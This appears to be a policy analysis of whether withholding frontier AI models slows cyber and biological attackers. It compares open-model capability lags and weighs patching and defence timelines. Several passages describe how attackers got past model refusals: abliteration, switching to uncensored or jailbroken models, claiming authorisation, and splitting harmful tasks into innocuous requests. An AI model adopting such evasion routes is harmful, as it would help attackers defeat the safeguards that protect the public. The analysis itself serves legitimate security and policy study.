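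Some 2026 tests bear on what an open model can contribute once someone has removed its refusals. A common method is abliteration, which alters the model's weights directly to suppress refusals. A commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point reports a pilot test of how models respond to terrorist misuse, in which abliterated open models had almost no guardrails left. But abliteration can also damage a model's abilities. The security company Tracebit ran 82 attacks on a practice network for *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* (2026). The original open model, Qwen3.8-27B, gained administrator access in 20.5% of its runs, compared with 2.3% for the abliterated versions.

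Those percentages are consistent with eight successes in 39 runs and one in 43, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The result also covers only one model and one way of removing refusals. If removing refusals often causes this kind of damage, tests that use an intact open model will overstate what an attacker can do with a modified one. An attacker with a damaged model would have more reason to want a frontier model's help, but would be less able to complete the task.

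### Which real attackers used several models?

Reports of real attacks often describe teams of AI agents, but multiple agents can run on a single model. A case supports the argument about combining models only if the attacker used at least two models and chose one for work that another had refused.

The clearest example became public in November 2026. *BOSSAI*, from the research unit of the security company Acronis, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The operator broke into universities and emergency services and took medical and personal data. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure for the attacks but refused every request to find or exploit a vulnerability. Chinese open models also refused to give hacking instructions, and sometimes responded with lectures on cyber law. The operator then turned to abliterated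 models, which are modified to suppress refusals, and ran them on local hardware.

Here the attacker clearly chose some models to do what others had refused to do. But the work was harder to divide between models than in the experiments, because finding and exploiting vulnerabilities is often both the hard part of an attack and the harmful part. The commercial models therefore refused to help where the attacker most needed it. The local models were less effective and had too little computing power, and the agents produced a large amount of output with many mistakes. The agents also skipped potentially lucrative targets, including a Honduran military base, because they treated these as outside their instructions.

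The refusals made the operator's work harder but did not prevent the breaches. This case does not show how much the commercial models contributed, because the operator might have built the same infrastructure by hand or with an open model. The refusals might also not have held. Several models asked for proof that the work was legal, and Acronis notes that the operator never tried giving them a forged letter of authorisation.

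The forged letter may not have been necessary. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) of Cisco Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, analysed logs of prompts that attackers had left on their own machines. Most of the attackers persuaded the first model to comply, usually just by saying that they had permission. One switched from a censored model to an uncensored version, which completed the task without objection. A refusal prompted that switch too, but the uncensored version seems to have done the whole task, which would make it a substitute for the first model rather than a complement to it.

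In another of these cases, a model objected to helping the operator of a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with traffic until it fails, but the attack tools already existed by then. A refusal this late leaves the attacker with most of the useful work done, and a weak open model might well be able to finish the rest. Biasini also found that the result depended largely on the attacker's skill. Novices got malicious programs that worked but had few functions, and they couldn't improve them, while experts built sophisticated ones.

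Other attackers used several models for reasons that had little to do with refusals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes a group with ties to China that combined Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts through a single service. All three companies' models have safeguards, and Google says the purpose was to pool accounts and share costs. Such a service would make it easy to try a refused request on another company's model, but Google doesn't report that the group did so. A second group with ties to China tested a tool that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them, which makes bans much less disruptive.

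Criminals' descriptions of their tools are a poor guide to which models they use. In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial models. Its customers might have believed they were no longer using frontier companies' models when all their requests still went to those companies.

Many attackers did not need a second model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Russian espionage group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data, and had Claude rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. In another, criminals suspected of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole an AI access key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others.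 An attacker with a stolen key may use a particular model only because the key gives access to it.

These attackers got a closed model to do openly harmful work, so they had little reason to give that work to a weaker one. This agrees with the biology test, in which splitting up a question helped only when the frontier model refused to answer it. If refusals become more reliable, more attackers may end up in the same position as the operator in Taiwan.

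Attackers can also split up a task without a second model. Brown and colleagues cite the January 2025 bombing outside a Las Vegas hotel as an example.

 

The bomber asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but never asked directly how to build a bomb. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, the attackers also split their intrusions into requests that each looked plausible, and sent them all to Claude. Both cases show that harmless-looking requests can serve an attack, but neither shows that a weaker model helped the attacker.

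### What investigators cannot see

A company that sells access to a model sees mainly what happens on its own platform. Anthropic, for instance, analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Such records can show what users asked Claude to do, but seldom what they did with the answers. If an attacker asks Claude for an ordinary program and then uses an open model on their own computer to add the harmful part, Anthropic receives the same request an honest programmer would send. Attackers who divide the work well are therefore less likely to appear in such reports.

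Investigators learn that an attacker used an open model on private hardware only if they gain access to the attacker's machine, find traces of the model in the attack, or hear about it from someone involved. Acronis could describe the local models in Taiwan because it had an unusually full view of the operator's systems. Talos worked from logs left by cloud-based AI tools, which over-represent attackers who use those tools and are careless with the evidence. A careful group that runs all its models on its own hardware could easily escape both kinds of investigation.

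A finished attack may not reveal which model helped make it. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who planned to use a previously unknown software flaw to get around two-factor authentication, the second check after a password. Google was highly confident that AI had helped them find and exploit the flaw, because their code had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google did not believe the model was Gemini but didn't identify another, so the code could have come from a frontier model, an open model or both.

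Even a complete record of an attack would not show what would have happened without the frontier model. Anthropic tries to judge how much AI helped in its cases by comparing an operation's speed, scale and depth with what the attacker could have done without AI. This is a sensible way to measure AI's overall effect, but investigators would have to estimate how the same attacker would have done with only the best open model to learn what withholding frontier models achieves.

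The published cases are also a selected sample. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical. Security companies have a commercial interest in striking stories, and AI companies have an interest in showing that they catch offenders. We therefore can't infer from the number of known cases what share of attackers combine models.

Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models in the cases it reported, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on a model's outputs). This finding is more reassuring, but the same uncertainty applies. The models' safeguards may be a large part of the explanation. But only approved organisations could use Mythos, and Fable had been on sale for less than three months by the end of August, with an interruption of more than two weeks. And if an attacker had used Fable only for ordinary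 programming and an open model for everything else, Anthropic might not have detected the misuse.

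## Can open models already do what withheld models do?

If an open model can do a whole task, an attacker doesn't need a frontier model, and no frontier company gets a chance to notice the attack. Researchers can't easily test this for every kind of attack, so most of them ask the narrower question of how many months or years the best open model lags behind closed ones.

### The lag in July 2026

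The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports two kinds of test. The first has 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest require ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Only eight of the 70 tasks are at the expert level, so the evidence is weakest for the abilities that companies most want to withhold.

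The second test is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, ending about level with Opus 4.5, a model just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best model at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives these results less weight because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it has trouble following a long plan.

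Together, the tests put the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models being compared always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker could give V4-Pro more than 40 tries for the cost of one with Opus 4.5, which helps when V4-Pro fails only by chance. Safeguards had little effect. V4-Pro occasionally refused a short task but complied after a few more attempts.

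All these figures describe past gaps. In April 2026 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. GLM-5.2 arrived two months later and matched the closed models of February. AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the April jumps. *How far behind are open models?* raises the same difficulty with an earlier pair. DeepSeek R1 passed a performance threshold 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview, but it is unclear whether 4.3 months was the gap when o1-preview came out or when R1 did. The two gaps differ if the frontier speeds up in between. According to the same analysis, the lag can also be exaggerated because the first model to pass a threshold has often had a lucky run, and testers usually try more closed models than open ones.

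### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16 and, as TechInformed confirmed, later published its weights. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model on ExploitBench and AISI's 32-step network attack. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. The table combines figures from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

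| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so the last column shows what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer would get. It fairly represents the ability that companies were withholding in July, and Kimi K3 was far below that level.

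Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten runs. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, so the lag measured by first completion was only about three months. The best closed models succeed in six or seven runs out of ten. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms. On a real network, the failed attempts might expose the attacker before one succeeded.

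The security company Irregular found a similar gap in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Kimi K3 was the first open model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025. It solved nothing in the hardest set, which requires finding new flaws in real software. Irregular thinks open models now have nearly all the basic security knowledge they need, and that closed models stay ahead mainly because they work more reliably over long periods and recover better from setbacks.

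Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. It produced a working attack in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

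Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains from showing that a rival is careless, but others found much the same ability in GLM-5.3. Lambert (2026) reports in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on Firefox that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited a web page. Lambert, who generally defends open models, accepts that GLM-5.3 has crossed the threshold Mythos Preview set. An open model had therefore nearly caught up in under five months on the test closest to Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview.

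Other estimates of GLM-5.3's lag range from four to seven months. CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, put the model about four months behind the leading US systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate of 6 to 7 months on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. With that lag, GLM-5.3 in August would match the leading models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 solved 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, against 9 of 10 for GPT-6 Astra in a similar but separate test.

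These estimates may disagree less about GLM-5.3's ability than they seem to. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend when it appeared. After a jump that large, a small difference in score can change the estimated lag by months. An open model that falls just short of Mythos Preview matches only closed models from before April, while a slightly better one matches a model from April. Lyptus Research avoided relying on single milestones by measuring how long a human would need for the tasks that models can complete. It found that open models trail by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. The length of task that the best models can handle has also been doubling about every 5.7 months since 2024, so an open model can do tasks roughly half as long as the best models can.

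By the time GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, frontier models had improved again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards off, both Astra models broke into it in every run they completed, while Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. AISI has not reported an open model's result on this network.

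### Biology, general ability and unreleased models

Across all subjects, Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, up from three in its earlier estimate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, but in hacking matched a model only four months older. A developer that concentrates on one field can evidently catch up faster there than in general, so a company deciding what to withhold can't infer the lag for a dangerous skill from a general index.

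No work on biology is as careful as AISI's work on hacking. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in both fields and placed it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Those refusals are a good sign for Opus, but they make the lag harder to measure. Outsiders can compare open models with a well-guarded closed one only if the developer lets them turn the safeguards off. As with the multiple-choice questions in the last section, a small lag in answering questions about biology doesn't necessarily mean a small lag in what someone could do in a laboratory.

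Published estimates of how far open models lag also leave out models that nobody outside the companies has seen. Tech Jacks Solutions relays Epoch AI's caveat that the true lag may therefore exceed four months. If a company finishes a model in January and announces it in April, its real lead is three months longer than the public record shows. Nobody can say whether this hidden lead is growing, because companies seldom publish when they finish their models. It helps defenders such as hospitals only if somebody uses the model on their behalf during those months.

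### The dispute over Mythos

In April, some security researchers doubted that Mythos Preview was so far ahead of other models. The best-known challenge came from AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how AISLE took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, isolated the code containing each one, and gave that code to eight small or cheap models, six of them open.

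All eight models found the first flaw, a 17-year-old error in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The second flaw, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old and much subtler. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full reasoning behind it, and the older Kimi K2 got part of the way. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the first flaw's severity perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as safe.

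A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported the first flaw after it was fixed. AISLE tested six of the models three times on each version of the code. The models caught the real flaw in all 18 runs, but they also reported a flaw in the fixed code in 12 of 18 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. This weakens the first result considerably, since a model that reported a flaw in all code would also have caught the real one every time.

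False alarms matter most when flaws are rare. Suppose one function in a thousand has a flaw, and a model wrongly flags two thirds of the sound ones, the average rate for these models on this single function. It would raise about 666 false alarms for every real flaw. An attacker could find the real flaws by trying to build an attack on each one reported, but that requires a model that can build attacks, and AISLE only asked its models to describe how they would build one.

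AISLE's test therefore left out the first and last steps of the work: finding the right code among hundreds of thousands of files, and turning the flaw into a working attack. Semgrep, another company that sells code-scanning software, restored part of the first step. It gave several models tools, named the files that contained the flaws and asked for vulnerabilities. No model, including frontier models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, identified either flaw in any trial. Most still failed when Semgrep pointed to the exact function. AISLE had also explained how the code fitted into the wider system and, in its OpenBSD question, hinted at the kind of error. Mythos Preview had started with a whole program and a request to find a flaw.

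Fort concedes much of this, acknowledging that the experiments do not show open models finding and exploiting such flaws from start to finish. His main claim is that the software around a model can narrow the search and weed out false alarms, so the choice of model matters less than Anthropic implied. AISLE's system has found more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. In May, Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and AISLE then found six more that Mythos had missed. Mythos did better in Firefox, where it accounted for 271 of the 423 security flaws that Mozilla fixed in April. AISLE's system also uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, so its successes are evidence that good engineering around a model helps, but only weak evidence that an attacker could manage with open models alone.

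The missing last step was a real barrier for a while. Neither GLM-5.2 in June nor Kimi K3 in July took full control of a target on ExploitBench, but GLM-5.3 could build working attacks in August. If AISLE meant in April that open models could replace Mythos Preview, it was wrong then, but the claim was much closer to true by the autumn.

### Does selling a frontier model help open models catch up?

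Distillation may be one reason the lag is short. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of requests, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers can include full records of how the stronger model worked through a long task. This spares the developer much of the slow and expensive work of finding out what a good solution looks like. Competitors can start using a model to catch up in this way on the day it goes on sale.

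On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

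People also disagree about how good a distilled model can be. A White House memorandum in April said that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only look comparable on some benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking ability of GLM-5.1, an earlier Z.ai model.

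The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the more specific charge that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3. This is unlikely to have been decisive, because Fable 5 was on sale for only three days in June and about two weeks in July before Kimi K3 appeared. Unless Moonshot had some other access, it could have used Fable's answers only late in training. Older Claude models had been available for much longer.

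The Decoder suggests that distillation could also explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at building exploits. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of good programming and very few attacks. If so, blocking those requests also limited Kimi K3's ability to build exploits, a benefit of gating dangerous functions that a count of blocked attackers would not include. However, the results would look the same if Moonshot had put little effort into hacking.

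GLM-5.3 suggests that the benefit doesn't last long. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reported that Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai credits the whole improvement to more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) and to artificial practice environments. Z.ai would be unlikely to advertise distillation if it had used it, but its account is plausible because a computer can check automatically whether an attack worked, and a developer can use that check to train a model without anyone else's examples.

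How much time gating gains against distillation depends on how quickly open developers could match a frontier model without distilling it. Suppose they would take A months from the model's completion if they worked alone, or D months from its general sale if they could distil it. If its developer gates the model for G months, an open equivalent arrives after A months or G + D months, whichever is sooner. If A is 9 and D is 4, again invented numbers, the open model arrives after four months without gating. Three months of gating delay it to seven months, five delay it to nine, and longer gating adds nothing. If distillation helps only modestly, so that A is 5, gating gains at most one month, however long it lasts. The US official's view implies something like the first case, and the views of the people who spoke to Reuters imply something closer to the second.

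The calculation assumes that the developer restricts access to the whole model. When a company restricts only certain functions, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do, anyone can immediately start distilling the model's ordinary programming ability. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview's skill at exploits grew out of this kind of general ability. Kaunismaa and colleagues narrowed the gap in chemistry between an open model and a stronger one by training the open model only on harmless answers. To keep a dangerous skill from open developers for longer, a company would probably have to withhold the harmless abilities that the skill builds on, which are what customers pay for.

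## What is a delay of some months worth?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the open model GLM-5.3 nearly matched its skill at building exploits before the end of August. Suppose the limits on Mythos only kept that skill from most attackers for a little under five months. Whether that delay justified the limits depends on what defenders could do in that time and how much of it they did.

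### The adaptation buffer

Some proposals for restricting AI are meant to keep dangerous abilities from criminals and terrorists indefinitely. Helen Toner (2025), a policy researcher, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that this is the wrong goal, because any fixed level of ability keeps getting cheaper to reach. An ability that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A government trying to keep that ability rare would have to monitor a growing number of people and would become less likely to succeed.

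Toner would instead treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. This is much the same as the preparation window, except that Toner also counts the time gained by forecasting a dangerous ability before any model has it. Defenders can therefore lengthen the buffer by forecasting earlier or by delaying wide access, and Toner favours both. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already urged governments to reduce the harm an ability causes once it spreads, since controlling its spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

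Anthropic's case for giving defenders Mythos first relies partly on the history of fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as security researchers had feared, but defenders now depend on them. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually favour defenders too, after a transition that "may be tumultuous". The head start is meant to make that transition less dangerous.

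A delay helps only if attackers have no other route to the ability in the meantime. It may end early if they can get the hard part of the work from a frontier model on general sale. Toner also mentions the danger that somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Even without such a technique, the delay for Mythos was short. In June, Anthropic thought other developers could match Mythos's hacking skills within six to 12 months, according to SecurityBrief UK, but GLM-5.3 came close in less than three.

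### How many flaws did defenders repair?

Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of only some members, and Anthropic thinks the programme's true impact is at least five times higher. The survey figures don't show how many flaws were repaired.

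Outsiders can follow only the open-source work. Anthropic's *coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) lists 37,966 possible flaws that Claude models had found by November 2. Security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the people, often volunteers, who maintain the programs, and it knew of fixes for 629. It had sent 3,225 of those reports without an independent check, so some are probably false alarms.

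The security company VulnCheck counted far fewer repairs than Anthropic's 629. It found 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). The counts differ because VulnCheck used each flaw's status in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic included every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic's figure is the better guide to whether the software is safer.

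VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also stresses that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November, but Anthropic's count of released repairs rose by 208 over the same two months. The table tracks that count from May, when Coopersmith (2026) quoted the dashboard on a security mailing list, through September, when VulnCheck's Garrity examined the records for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

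| Open-source flaws | May 22 | Early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known repair | 1,499 | about 1,900 | 4,458 |

The September column roughly marks the end of the preparation window. By then, all the flaws reported by May 22 had passed 90 days, the software industry's usual period for keeping a new flaw secret. Even if all 421 repairs were for flaws in that first group, about three quarters of the group still had no known repair. The real share without a repair was probably somewhat lower, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the early reports without checking them. But Anthropic had predicted in May that many more repairs would arrive soon, and most of those had not arrived when GLM-5.3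 was released.

Companies that fix their own code have moved faster. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many fixes as usual. Epoch AI found a spike in the flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, and thinks it came at least partly from flaws becoming easier to find. Companies usually publish a flaw together with its fix, so Glasswing may have done the most good in the commercial software that the dashboard leaves out.

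Attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start for defenders would produce the same result, because they would have fixed the flaws before attackers could use them.

### Where the time goes

After a model finds a possible flaw, somebody has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company had found over 29,000 candidates by October but had reviewed only about 6,000. While reports wait, other people find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

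Claude's severity ratings are of limited use in deciding which reports to handle first. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Sending reports without review is quicker for Anthropic but leaves the checking to maintainers. Poireault writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had examined 34 of them by early November, and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. The curl project had stopped taking private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in late October because of what it called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

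Anthropic reported in May that repairs for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to write. This average probably leaves out flaws that had not yet been repaired, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so that they could keep up. Models can draft repairs, but the repairs are not always good. For *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six complex flaws. The models often blocked one way of exploiting a flaw but left another open, or changed how the program behaved. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and stronger models have appeared since, but a maintainer would still be unwise to accept such a repair without reading it.

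Users then have to install the repair. Attackers can also learn from it where the flaw was. Mythos Preview could turn such known flaws into working exploits, so installing the repair late becomes more dangerous once attackers have a similar model. The rating agency Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October. At that rate, installation alone would take up most of a five-month window.

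Anthropic wrote in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (2026) that the partners had found many flaws but that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### Do the gates mainly slow defenders?

The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that withholding frontier models makes everyone less safe. He thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because the companies that run them have teams to watch for abuse and block it. Attackers can instead use open models that are only a few months behind, remove the safeguards and train them further for hacking. A skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation by traditional methods. Saxe expects defenders to gain more than attackers from wide access, because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and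 control the software under attack. He favours selling frontier hacking ability widely through closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse.

Saxe wrote this on July 1, and GLM-5.3 confirmed his point about open models within two months. His claim about closed models is harder to reconcile with the cases in the third section, where a Russian espionage group used Claude at every stage of its operations. Attackers who avoid Claude don't appear in Anthropic's records, so nobody knows whether they are more common than those who use it. An attacker's choice would also depend on what the closed model offered. While open models still couldn't take full control of a target on ExploitBench, a Mythos that anyone could use for hacking would have been worth some risk of detection, especially to an attacker with stolen accounts.

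Restricting access does hinder defenders, though some more than others. Anthropic's public models "block most cyber work", according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), so security teams that want fuller access have to apply. The lowest of the programme's three tiers covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and is open to applications from security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers who have reported flaws before. Only organisations can apply for the second, which also allows authorised test attacks on systems. The third, which covers power grids, flight systems and the like, is limited to a small group that Anthropic vets with the US government.

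A beginner who has never reported a flaw doesn't fit any of these descriptions. A clinic with no security staff might be able to apply as critical infrastructure but would have nobody to use the model. Such defenders benefit mainly when a supplier fixes the software they run, and only if they install the fix. Anthropic now also sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure and offers free scans to established open-source projects, though *OSS Scanner* (2026) warns that the scans suit only projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws.

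Wider access to Mythos would have done little for maintainers like Stenberg, who already receive more reports than they can easily handle. It would have helped companies with programmers ready to repair their own code, and Saxe is most persuasive about those that spent the summer outside Glasswing. But much of the work he recommends needs no frontier model. He wants organisations to close administrator pages that anyone on the internet can reach, require a second check at login and replace software with known flaws. Anthropic gave network defenders similar advice in May. Withholding Mythos gave organisations a few more months to do this work.

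### Why biological defence takes longer

A software company can send a finished fix to all its customers in a day, but most biological defences have to be manufactured, and often tested on people first. Toner's examples, which she offers as a non-expert's sketch, include drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens, stocks of protective equipment, better outbreak monitoring, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening could probably start fairly quickly, because it mostly means checking orders that companies already process. A new vaccine needs trials and factories, and a stockpile needs a government willing to pay for it before there is an outbreak. A frontier model might speed up the research but would do much less to shorten these later stages.

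Suppose withholding keeps an ability from attackers for six months, and defenders start work on the first day. In the first software case, they take one month to find and check the flaws, half a month to write repairs and three months to install them. In the second, overloaded maintainers take five months to write the repairs. The biological programme takes three years. The half month and the three months are based on figures from Anthropic and Moody's, and the other durations are invented for illustration.

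| | Software, prompt repair | Software, overloaded maintainers | Biological defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months defenders need | 4.5 | 9 | 36 |
| Months exposed without a delay | 4.5 | 9 | 36 |
| Months exposed after a six-month delay | 0 | 3 | 30 |

A six-month delay is more than enough in the first software case, where maintainers are prompt and any delay beyond 4.5 months gains nothing. It is too short when maintainers are slow, and it covers only a sixth of the time that the biological programme needs. The delay is still worth having in the biological case because it removes six months of exposure, and each further month of delay would remove another. If a biological attack could kill far more people than a cyberattack, the delay might even be worth more there than in the software case. But a government that relied on the delay alone would leave its population exposed for another two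 and a half years.

The calculation is too pessimistic about biology because it assumes that attackers are ready to strike on the day they get the model, when they would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. But it also assumes that somebody pays for the defences from the first day, which is too optimistic.

Biological defenders can also start before a dangerous model exists. Protective equipment and outbreak monitoring are useful whichever model an attacker eventually uses, whereas a programmer can't repair a flaw that nobody has found. If the three-year programme began two years before the frontier model appeared, a six-month delay would leave six months of exposure instead of 30. Without that early start, the model would have to be withheld for two and a half years to get the same result, which is several times the recent open-model lag. In 2025, Toner thought it was already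 time to start preparing for known pathogens, since OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats.

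## When did freely available parts defeat a control on the best technology?

A restriction can fail before anyone copies the restricted technology. In the 1990s the United States tried to keep potential enemies from using its most accurate satellite navigation and its fastest computers. Navigation users got around the restriction by adding a cheap complement to the signal they were allowed to use, and computer users did so by joining many ordinary machines into a substitute for the fastest ones.

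### How civilians repaired a degraded GPS signal

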